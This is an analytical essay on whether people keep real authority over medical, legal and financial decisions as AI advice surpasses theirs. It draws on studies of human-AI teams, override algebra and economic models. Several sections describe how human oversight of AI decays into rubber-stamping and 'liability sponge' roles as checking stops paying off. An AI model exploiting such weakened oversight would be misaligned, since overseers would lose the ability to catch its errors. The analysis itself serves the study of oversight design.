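# Will people still make high-stakes decisions once AI advice is better than theirs?

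## What does it mean for a person to be in charge of a decision?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now suggest diagnoses, score loan applicants, rank job candidates and propose military targets. In many of these settings, a person still makes the formal decision. For example, a doctor signs the prescription, a loan officer approves the credit, or a commander authorises the strike. These decisions are high-stakes because they can seriously affect someone's health, liberty, livelihood, money or life. When AI advice was plainly worse than an expert's judgement, there was an obvious reason to keep the expert. Once the advice is better, it is less clear who will want the expert involved, or whether the expert's approval will change anything.

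Akido, an American healthcare company, already treats patients under such an arrangement. A medical assistant or community health worker sits with the patient and follows prompts from Akido's ScopeAI software, which adapts them as the conversation goes on. The software then produces a clinical report with a preliminary diagnosis, a treatment plan and a log of justifications. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area*, a licensed provider reviews and approves every recommendation, and one provider can oversee a team of assistants. Pennic (2026) reported in *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI* that the company was extending the software across 100 clinics and its virtual and field services, for a million patients.

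### Formal and real authority

Officially, the provider decides, because no plan takes effect without the provider's approval. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* calls this right to decide formal authority. It distinguishes formal authority from real authority, the effective control over decisions, and builds an economic model on the difference between the two.

One provider at such a clinic might read the whole report, phone the assistant about a symptom the diagnosis doesn't explain, and change the drug. Another, with forty plans waiting, might approve each one after glancing at the summary. Both have the same formal authority, but the second has almost no real authority.

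Some of that lost control passes to the software. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management, uses Aghion and Tirole's distinction to argue that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. ScopeAI influences the decision before there is any plan to approve, because its prompts affect which symptoms come up in the conversation. Whoever designs those prompts, or decides how many plans a provider must clear in an hour, also gains some control over every treatment without signing for any of them. So when a doctor loses real authority, it sometimes goes to a manager or a software company rather than to a machine.

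### In the loop, on the loop, and full automation

Two common terms for these arrangements are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop." With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. In practice, the arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A doctor too busy to review a treatment plan holds it up if it needs her approval, but lets it through if it goes ahead in ten minutes unless she objects.

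Under full automation, nobody has to approve each decision and nobody stands ready to stop it. This requires autonomous AI, meaning AI that can complete a task without a human having to act. People may still set limits in advance or read the logs every week, and Baum and Laux count both as further forms of being on the loop. But a weekly review may catch a wrong prescription only after the patient has taken the drug, in which case it can protect only later patients.

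One machine can combine several arrangements. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a person is in charge of "the car" or "the treatment" as a whole, rather than of a particular decision. In medicine, PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) sorts products into four levels (assistive, semi-autonomous, supervised autonomy and full autonomy) and places most commercial products in the lower two.

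These labels describe formal arrangements, and a person with a weaker formal role can have more real authority. A mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop even if it becomes routine, and Baum and Laux point out that a well-prepared monitor with a working switch may give better protection than someone who clicks "approve" all day. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" when companies use it to make a product sound safe. They advise asking what effect the person has and whether anyone has evidence of it.

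### What "better advice" can mean

The claim that an AI's advice is better than a doctor's is ambiguous, and the ambiguity affects what is left for the doctor to do.

AI advice that is better than a person's may be better only on average. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 patients have routine complaints and 50 have a rare combination of illnesses. The software gets 912 of the routine cases and 25 of the rare ones right, for a total of 937. The doctor gets 855 and 40, for a total of 895. The software is better on average, but the best arrangement is to let it decide the routine cases and leave the rare ones to the doctor, for a total of 952. Researchers call it complementarity when a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. The gain depends on someone recognising the 50 rare cases as rare, because a doctor who overrides the software in the wrong cases will lower the total.

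A much stronger claim is that the advice is better in every type of case. A "type" is any group of cases that the doctor could pick out before knowing the outcome, using everything the doctor can observe, including hunches. If the software is more likely to be right than the doctor in every such group, then no rule for when the doctor should overrule it will raise the expected number of correct decisions, and accuracy is no longer a reason to give the doctor the last word. This claim is far harder to establish than better accuracy on average, because rare types provide few test cases and new types keep appearing.

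Both claims assume that everyone agrees on what a right answer is, but the quality of advice can also depend on the values of the person it affects. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a system that calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions will be available if needed. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a practising Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust for it. Even when no medical fact is in dispute, the better choice can depend on what the patient cares about, as when one treatment offers more months of life and another offers fewer months with less pain.

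Doctors have no automatic advantage over software in meeting this standard, because they have to ask patients what they value, and software can ask too. The standard suits medicine and personal finance, where the decision is supposed to serve the person it affects. It fits parole less well, because a parole board has to weigh the public's safety against the prisoner's wishes and cannot decide by the prisoner's values alone.

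### A test of a substantive role

Three questions separate a substantive role from a ceremonial one:

1. How often would the outcome differ without the person?
2. Are those differences improvements?
3. Did the person have the information, time and power to refuse?

How often a doctor changes the outcome should be measured against the same process without the approval step, so that the AI's recommendation takes effect directly. If the rules still required approval, removing the doctor would stop treatment entirely, and the doctor would trivially affect every outcome. Counting overrides, which are human decisions that depart from the AI's recommendation, can mislead. The count may include a doctor who rewords a plan without changing the treatment, and it misses a doctor who changes the outcome by catching a missing symptom while the software is still drafting the plan.

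How often a person changes decisions shows that they affect outcomes, but not whether they improve them. Suppose a doctor changes 30 out of 1,000 plans, and 20 of the changes help while 10 do equal harm. The net gain is 10 patients. If 10 changes helped and 20 did harm, the doctor would still have real authority, but patients would be better off if the doctor had none. In general, a person's contribution per case is the share of cases they change multiplied by the average effect of a change, which can be negative. That average should account for severity, since preventing one fatal dose may outweigh ordering many needless blood tests. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly judge human oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

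Even if results are what count, we should also ask about a reviewer's information, time and power, because very different reviewers can have identical results. A doctor who approved 1,000 treatment plans unchanged may have checked them all and agreed, or may never have looked. The difference would show only when a plan contained a dangerous dose, which a doctor who checks could catch. Baum and Laux likewise point out that someone monitoring a system who deliberately leaves a good output alone has no effect on that output, but would have stopped a defective one.

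Crootof and colleagues say that a person might legitimately bear responsibility for a final decision if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which deals with research rather than medicine, says that in practice the person must be able to inspect the evidence and any objections, request further checks, and override the recommendation or pass it to someone else.

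Information is probably the hardest of these to secure. A provider who knows the patient only through the AI's report can notice contradictions in the report but not a symptom that nobody recorded. Baum and Laux suggest gauging this dependence by asking whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display could not operate the same way without it. Such dependence is not always a defect, but it does make the surgeon a weaker check on the display. Power depends partly on what happens after a refusal. If a doctor must explain every rejected plan to a manager but never has to explain an approval, the doctor has the right to refuse but is discouraged from using it.

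A rubber stamp is a human approval that almost never changes the outcome and rests on no independent judgement. Both halves of the definition are necessary. An attentive doctor who agrees with excellent software is not a rubber stamp, even if her measurable effect on patients is just as small. (The law has its own test, meaningful human involvement, for whether a person's part is real enough that a decision does not count as automated.)

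### Four sources of demand

Someone has to want a human decision-maker enough to pay for one, and there are four possible reasons.

One reason to involve a person in a decision is to make it more accurate. The person can catch errors, adjust general advice to an unusual case, or take over when the system fails. The law may also require a person. A hospital may employ a doctor to approve prescriptions because they are not valid otherwise, whether or not the doctor improves them. Organisations and the public may also want someone to hold responsible, whom a court can find liable or a professional body can discipline. Finally, some people may prefer to deal with a person. A patient may want to hear bad news from a human being, and a defendant may feel insulted by being sentenced by a machine, whether or not the sentence is fair.

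Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that policymakers might have in mind when they require a human, most of which fit under these headings. The corrective and resilience roles concern accuracy, the accountability role concerns responsibility, and the dignitary role is largely about preference. Two others are harder to classify. The "friction" role uses people to slow a process down, which can be useful when a regulator wants to restrain high-speed trading, for example. The "warm body" role protects someone's job. Here the preference is the worker's, and it becomes a legal requirement if the profession can persuade lawmakers to write one.

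Better AI directly affects only one of the four sources of demand for a human decision-maker, the wish for added accuracy. As the advice improves, the person has fewer errors to catch, and if it becomes better than the person's judgment in every type of case, that demand disappears. A legal requirement stays in force until someone repeals it. The wish for a responsible person, or simply for a human, may weaken as people get used to the machines, but greater accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will.

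### How a role outlives its effect

A person can keep a formal role in a decision after they have stopped affecting its outcome. Suppose a hospital adopts software that makes a serious error in one treatment plan out of ten. Doctors catch most of the errors, so the regulator makes their approval mandatory. Some years later, the error rate is one in a thousand, and a doctor who reads 50 plans a day sees a serious error about once a month. Reading a plan carefully takes as long as before, and the doctor nearly always agrees with it, so the hospital assigns more plans to each doctor, and the doctors begin to skim. They also get less practice at making diagnoses. Baum and Laux cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as an irony of automation that the job left to the human is often more demanding and the human has less practice at it.

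No one in this story ever has much reason to abolish the signature. Signing now takes little effort, the regulation still requires it, and patients may still find it reassuring. Anyone who proposed dropping it would risk being blamed for the next error, even one that the doctors would have missed anyway.

The signature may become more useful to the organisation as it loses its effect on treatment. Crootof and colleagues describe "stand-in" roles, in which a person's presence serves as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, and they suspect that many humans in the loop now fill such roles. They also borrow the term "liability sponge" from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang, for a person who takes the legal and moral blame when a system fails. That person needs a name and a licence, but no control over the outcome. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious failure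 of badly designed oversight because it creates an illusion of human control, in which the doctor is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

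## When the AI is better, does a person's final say still improve the decision?

In some fields, there is already reason to doubt that a person will make decisions more accurate. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) works through a medical case in steps, as a doctor would, deciding what to ask about the patient's history, ordering tests, and ordering more if the results warrant them. Microsoft researchers published a study of it in *Science* in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

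In the test that Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*, a doctor or AI system starts with a short summary that doesn't give the diagnosis away, then asks questions and orders medical tests. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case record, and makes up a realistic result if the record has none. Another program scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the true one, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

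Microsoft's MAI-DxO scored 83% on 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. It outscored physicians without ordering every available test. In a preprint of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), one version reached 79.9% with tests costing an estimated $2,397 per case, while OpenAI's o3 model on its own reached 78.6% at $7,850.

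The complex cases probably exaggerate the system's lead over ordinary medical care. A journal publishes such cases because they are puzzling, and a generalist would normally refer them to a specialist, but the study included no specialist teams. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still 33 percentage points. But both sets are simulations in which someone had already examined the patient and recorded the findings. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, comparing the system's assessments with those of physicians working independently.

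In forecasting, professionals and the best AI programs perform about equally well. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or "bots." *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 93% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The result also depends on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

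Other comparisons had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best models level with people who have exceptional forecasting records. A year after writing that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he now thought they were close. At the time, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AFP later reported that AI systems had finished first and second.

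All of these studies compare people with machines. To find out whether a person should have the final say, researchers also have to measure how well the two do together.

### How people and AI do together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers, selected from 5,126, and yielded 370 effects. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

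On average, combinations of a human and an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was small by convention, with a Hedges' g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations. The combinations did better than the human alone, with a g of 0.64.

The result depended heavily on who was better alone:

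| Who was better alone | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| The human | +0.46 |
| The AI | −0.54 |

So human involvement improved results when the AI was weaker than the person and worsened them when it was stronger. The loss is easy to miss because even when the AI was better, the combination still beat the human alone by 0.74. A hospital that compares its doctors' decisions before and after they get such a tool will see a large improvement, and may never learn that the tool would have done better by itself.

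One experiment in the collection shows the pattern clearly because it changed the task but kept the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves, which fits both results.

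The averages are only a rough guide because results varied enormously between experiments, the participants included crowdworkers and students as well as doctors, and about 85% of the effects came from tasks with a fixed set of options. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the person and the AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, though the gain could be due to chance. Some popular remedies, including showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI different parts of a task in advance.

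Most of the experiments also tested AI systems far weaker than today's, because they date from January 2020 to June 2023.

Two later trials gave doctors GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on diagnosing written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), by many of the same researchers, tested 92 physicians on deciding what to do for a patient rather than on diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

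The second trial is more encouraging for doctors because they kept up with the software, but neither trial showed that they improved on it. Similarly, in a field experiment at a European savings bank, giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice did not make the advice worse.

### When overriding the AI helps

A little algebra shows why a person's final say is so much less useful when the AI is good. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. Let *d* be the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and let *f* be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides by mistake. Across all cases, the reviewer repairs a share d·e and spoils a share f·(1−e). The error rate after review is

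e − d·e + f·(1−e)

and this is lower than e only if

**d·e > f·(1−e)**

Suppose a doctor corrects 60% of an AI's errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 cases contain 100 errors, and she corrects 60 of them. She does more good than harm if she wrongly changes fewer than 60 of the 900 correct outputs, or about 6.7%. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, she corrects 6 of the 10 errors, and she does more good than harm only if she wrongly changes fewer than 6 of the 990 correct outputs, or about 0.6%.

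| AI error rate (e) | Highest f at which review breaks even, if d = 60% | How many times likelier an override must be on a wrong output than on a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% | 9 |
| 5% | 3.2% | 19 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 999 |

The last column is d divided by f at the break-even point, and it does not depend on how many errors the doctor catches. It measures how good her reasons for overriding the AI have to be. When the AI is wrong one time in a hundred, a vague sense that something is off justifies an override only if she is about a hundred times as likely to get that sense from a wrong output as from a right one.

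Even an excellent doctor can make a better AI's decisions worse if she overrides it whenever she disagrees. Suppose the decision is a simple yes or no, and she is right 90% of the time whether or not the AI is. If the AI is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 9 of those errors but spoils 99 of its 990 correct answers. The final error rate is 10%, the same as hers alone, because her answer replaces the AI's every time they differ. To improve on a better AI, she has to accept its answer in most of the cases where she thinks it is wrong.

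The scores from the MAI-DxO study suggest how rarely a physician could wrongly overrule the system without lowering accuracy. The system missed 17% of the complex cases. If its misses were unrelated to the physicians' own, a physician with reference books would correctly diagnose 36% of the cases it missed. Even if she overruled the system in all of those cases, she could reject only about 7% of its correct diagnoses before doing worse than the system alone. Her own diagnosis would be wrong in 64% of the cases the system got right, so she would have to defer in nearly nine out of ten of the cases where she was wrong and it was right, without knowing which ones they were.

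The inequality also helps to interpret the hotel-review and bird-picture tasks. On the hotel reviews, the AI's error rate was 27%, and it rose to 31% with people involved. If people fixed 30% of the AI's errors, they must also have changed about 17% of its correct answers to wrong ones. On the birds, the error rate fell from 27% to 10%, so people fixed at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they left all its correct answers alone.

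So far, every mistake has counted the same. If a missed error does *H* units of harm on average and a mistaken override does *h*, the condition becomes d·e·H > f·(1−e)·h. If errors are ten times as harmful as mistaken overrides, the doctor facing a 1% error rate can spoil up to 6% of correct outputs, instead of 0.6%, before review does more harm than good. This is probably the best argument for keeping a reviewer on a very accurate system, but it works only where a mistaken override does little harm, which isn't true of delaying a treatment or jailing a defendant.

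The value of *d* also depends on the system, not just the reviewer. A better system has usually stopped making the obvious mistakes, and those that remain are likely to be hard for people to spot too. If so, *d* falls along with *e*, and the limit on *f* is even tighter than the table suggests.

### Radiologists and judges

Radiologists should be good candidates for complementarity, because they often know things about a patient that an image-reading program does not. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) tested this with professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The researchers separately varied whether a radiologist saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the image, and its predictions were more accurate than most of the radiologists'.

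Seeing the patient's history made the radiologists more accurate, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure. The radiologists had useful information of their own and good advice from the AI, but they failed to combine the two.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view. They also treated it as independent of their own view, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a radiologist and an AI look at a shadow on a lung, and each raises the chance of disease from 50% to 80%. If they relied on separate evidence, the combined chance would be about 94%. If they both relied on the same shadow, it would still be 80%. Relying on the same evidence also leads to shared errors, and a reviewer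 is unlikely to catch an error that she would have made herself.

The researchers then worked out that, given how radiologists actually behave, it was best to give some cases to the AI alone and others to a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. Under this arrangement, a doctor would not sign off on every case.

The same problem arises outside the laboratory in bail decisions. An American judge decides whether a defendant goes home or to jail before trial, based largely on a prediction of whether the defendant will come back to court or commit another crime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers relied partly on the fact that some judges are more lenient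 than others. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the algorithm pick more of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate, and compared the results.

In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm could reduce crime (including failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The judges never saw the algorithm, but the study suggests what their overrides might have been like. The researchers also built a model that used the information on file to predict what a judge would decide. Following its predictions would have worked better than following the judges' actual decisions. Whatever the judges picked up in the courtroom that was missing from the file, such as a defendant's manner, seems to have made their decisions worse on the whole.

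In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges' real overrides of an algorithm's recommendations. When overriding, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use more relevant private information and to react less strongly to dramatic recent events.

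Whether judges should be able to override the algorithm may therefore depend on the judge. Giving every judge the same discretion allows a few judges' good overrides but also many judges' bad ones. A court would do better if it could identify the judges who override well, but that requires a record of each judge's overrides and a way to estimate what would have happened if the judge had followed the algorithm.

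The bail results rest on a narrow idea of a good decision. A judge who releases a risky defendant because he is a sick child's only carer has not necessarily made a prediction error. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore test some other goals that judges might have, such as preventing violent crime. The algorithm still does better than the judges, but no dataset covers everything a judge might reasonably care about.

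### Private information and unusual cases

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best case for overriding a formula in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula that is usually right predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If you know that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula.

The broken leg is such a good reason to overrule the formula because it has three features that don't often occur together: it almost settles the question, the formula doesn't include it, and nobody could mistake it for something else. Evidence like that easily exceeds the 99 to 1 threshold. The same is true when a doctor knows that her patient is allergic to the recommended drug and the allergy is missing from the record. Most hunches are not this strong, though the judges in the bail studies presumably thought that theirs were.

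A person can improve on the AI's decisions in unusual cases, even without private information. The software in the earlier example was wrong half the time on rare combinations of illnesses. At that error rate, a reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors still helps overall if they spoil fewer than 60% of the correct outputs. A person can also help when a disease is new or a faulty scanner feeds the software bad images.

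But recognising such cases is a separate skill, which people who are good at the underlying task may lack. It gets harder when the AI has been right about the last several hundred patients. People also aren't always better than software at unusual cases. The system's lead over generalists was larger on the journal cases in the MAI-DxO study, which were selected for being strange, than on ordinary emergencies.

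People who have information the AI lacks don't necessarily need the final say to improve the decision. If a doctor notices an allergy that is missing from the software's data, she can overrule its recommendation, or she can enter the allergy and get a new one. Her observation improves the decision either way, but entering it may be better if, like the radiologists, she is better at noticing things than at weighing them against a prediction. Likewise, a forecaster without the power to overrule the AI can improve accuracy by making an independent forecast for someone to average with the AI's.

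For accuracy, then, a person needs the final say only when they can't give the system the information they have, don't have time to, or have good reason to think the system will misuse it. A patient may tell her doctor something she doesn't want on any record. An experienced nurse may be sure that a patient is deteriorating but unable to put what she has seen into words. Sometimes the system is plainly malfunctioning, and giving it more information won't help.

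## Why would anyone pay for a person who does not improve the decision?

Even when software predicts outcomes better than a doctor does, someone still has to decide which outcomes are worth having. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide a decision into prediction (how likely each outcome is) and judgement (how much each outcome is worth). AI makes prediction cheaper, and when something gets cheaper, people usually want more of whatever they use with it. Better AI could therefore make human judgement more valuable.

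### Can AI learn judgement?

Suppose surgery would cure a patient's throat cancer 90% of the time, but she would always lose her voice. Radiotherapy would cure it 80% of the time and leave her voice intact. If she values a cure at 100 and her voice at *v*, surgery is worth 90 to her and radiotherapy is worth 80 + *v*. She should choose surgery only if *v* is less than 10, and she can't learn *v* from the predictions, however accurate they become.

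But an AI could ask the patient about her priorities, as a doctor would, compare her with thousands of earlier patients, or infer her priorities from other choices she has made. It could then treat her judgement as another thing to predict, by forecasting what she would choose after careful thought. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) describes giving an AI the right objective as a remaining challenge, because someone has to define the goals and put them into digital form. That is probably less of an obstacle now that people can explain their goals to a language model in ordinary words.

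Some judgements are harder for an AI to learn. A patient who has never lived without a voice may have no settled preference for the AI to discover, so she has to form one. An AI also can't study any one person's preferences to learn how many harmless defendants a court should jail to prevent one violent crime. People disagree about that, and someone needs the right to decide.

However, the need for judgement in these two cases is a weak reason to pay a doctor or a judge to approve each decision. The preference about the voice belongs to the patient, and the trade-off in bail decisions arguably belongs to the legislature, which could set it once for thousands of cases. So the need for judgement is a good reason to keep patients and voters in charge.

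### Why good advice discourages checking

A hospital could instead pay the doctor to check the AI's recommendations, but the doctor would have to find checking worth the effort. Aghion and Tirole's 1997 paper on formal and real authority models when a boss advised by a subordinate will bother to investigate. The same algebra fits a doctor advised by an AI.

The doctor has several treatments to choose from. Some would be disastrous, so if she knew nothing she would rather do nothing than pick one at random. With some effort, she can work out the best treatment herself with probability *x*. If she fails, she can take the AI's recommendation. Let *e* be the chance that the AI is informed (it was the AI's error rate in the earlier inequality, but not here). Let *α* be the chance that the AI's preferred treatment is also hers. If the right treatment is worth *B* to her and any other is worth nothing,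 she can expect

xB + (1 − x)αeB − the cost of her effort

When she succeeds in working out the best treatment, she gains *B* if the AI would have let her down, and nothing if it would have recommended the same treatment anyway. Her return on investigating is therefore proportional to

**1 − αe**

If the AI is informed half the time and shares her preference 60% of the time, her return from checking is 70% of *B*. If both figures rise to 95%, that return falls to about 10% of *B*. Checking takes as much work as before, so she will do less of it. She keeps her formal authority, but real authority passes to the source of the recommendations.

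The AI's goals affect the reviewer's return as much as its knowledge does. Suppose the AI is informed 95% of the time, but she suspects that an insurer designed it to save money and thinks it shares her preference only 30% of the time. Her return rises back above 70%. A reviewer has the least reason to check an adviser that is competent and shares her preferences.

In Aghion and Tirole's original setting, subordinates work harder on their proposals when they don't expect the boss to overrule them, so the boss gains something by not checking. That benefit doesn't carry over to software, which doesn't need the encouragement.

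If a doctor would bear all the consequences of a mistake, she can stop checking a good AI without being lazy or biased, because checking would achieve little. Skipping the check becomes a problem when someone else would bear most of the consequences. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. Her gain from checking is proportional to the AI's error rate.

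In Huang and colleagues' illustrative example, a failure costs the employer twice as much as it costs the worker, and the employer bears only 30% of the cost of her effort. One type of worker then stops checking once the AI is right 87.5% of the time, but the employer would want her to do at least some checking until the AI was right 98.4% of the time. Between those two accuracy levels, the employer is paying for a check that doesn't happen. The employer may not notice, because it sees results rather than effort, and most of the results are good.

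In the model, a small difference in two workers' ability to spot errors can also lead one to do the task by hand and the other to leave it to the AI. A better AI can make some workers less valuable to their employer because they respond by checking less, while workers who are good at checking can become more valuable.

### Giving people authority to keep them working

An employer could try to solve this problem by giving the worker the final say. Athey and colleagues study this by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model so that an informed AI always picks what the employer wants, while the person may want something else. For example, a lorry driver might prefer a route through a friend's town.

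If the driver has the final say, her return on investigating is proportional to 1 − αe, as before, except that α now measures how much she gains from the AI's choice compared with her own favourite. If the AI has the final say, she affects the outcome only when the AI finds nothing, so her return is proportional to 1 − e. She therefore has less reason to investigate under AI authority whenever α is less than 1, a danger Athey and colleagues describe as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel."

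Suppose the driver gains half as much from the AI's choice as from her own favourite, while her favourite is worth 90% as much to the employer as the AI's choice. Suppose also that the cost of her effort rises with its square, and that without an AI she would always work out what to do. The employer's expected payoff, as a share of the best possible, is then:

| Chance that the AI is informed | Person has the final say | AI has the final say |
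|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.90 | – |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 95% | 0.92 | 0.95 |

When the AI is informed half the time, the driver's own chance of working out the best route falls from 100% to 75% if she has the final say, and to 50% if she doesn't. The employer should therefore give her the final say, though it would do even better without the AI. When the AI is informed 95% of the time, the employer should let the AI decide.

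Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be, because people work harder when they can't count on it. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations are particularly bad for the person, so that she investigates to avoid them. A hospital would be unlikely to do this openly, because it would have to give doctors worse advice about today's patients to keep them alert for the cases the AI would miss.

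Authority also motivates the person only because she wants something different from the employer. If both want the same thing, α is 1 and the two returns are equal, so having the final say doesn't change her effort. This would be true of a doctor and a hospital that both want only the patient's recovery. (Real doctors may also take more care over decisions they feel are theirs, which the model leaves out.) The employer in Athey and colleagues' model wants the person's effort only because the AI sometimes fails, and would let a perfect AI decide.

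### When every decision needs a human act

If the law requires a person's approval before anyone can act, employers have a reason to pay that person no matter how good the AI becomes. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) provides a model for working out what that person would earn.

In their model, each person's knowledge, *z*, is the share of problems she can solve alone. Anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable "solver," and each request takes a fraction *h* of the solver's working time. One solver can therefore support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers with knowledge *z*. If *h* is one half and the workers can solve 85% of problems alone, one solver can support about 13 of them.

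In the model, AI is a supply of identical agents that run on computing power, or "compute." An autonomous agent can do anything that a person with the same knowledge can do. A non-autonomous agent, which either can't act alone or is legally forbidden to, can only advise a person who is handling the problem.

Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, developed the theory of organisations that Ide and Talamàs build on. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) distinguishes three regimes, depending on what is scarce.

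In the first regime, there are more problems worth solving than compute to solve them. Every hour of AI time spent helping a person could have gone to another problem, so AI time has a price. People of all abilities have jobs, because their work saves compute.

In the second regime, compute is abundant enough to be free, and the AI is autonomous. Problems are scarce, so income goes to whoever owns them, such as a hospital with patients or a bank with clients. Nobody will hire a person who knows less than the AI, but people who know more can still earn a living by handling the problems it fails to solve.

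In the third regime, compute is just as abundant, but every problem needs a person to provide what Garicano describes as "judgment, accountability, or a physical act." Human time is now scarce, and all income goes to workers. He says radiology still needs a person, partly because of liability.

Wages in each regime follow from the requirement that employers break even. Suppose that the AI can solve 85% of problems, *h* is one half, and human knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in one of Ide and Talamàs's own illustrations. Suppose also that there are at least two problems for every person. If a solved problem is worth 1, people earn:

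| Share of problems the person can solve alone | Before AI | Scarce compute | Abundant autonomous AI | Abundant AI that needs a human act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

When autonomous AI is abundant, the best expert supervises 13.3 AI agents and raises their success rate from 85% to 100%, so she earns 13.3 × 0.15, or 2.00. Someone who can solve 90% of problems raises the success rate by only 5 points and earns 0.67. Someone who can solve 50% earns nothing, because they can't improve on a free AI that can solve 85%.

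If the law requires a human act, a person who can solve half the problems earns 0.85. The AI helps her for free, so each of her problems has an 85% chance of success, and competition between employers passes the whole value on to her. A person who could solve none of the problems would earn the same. Employers pay them both because no problem can go ahead without a person.

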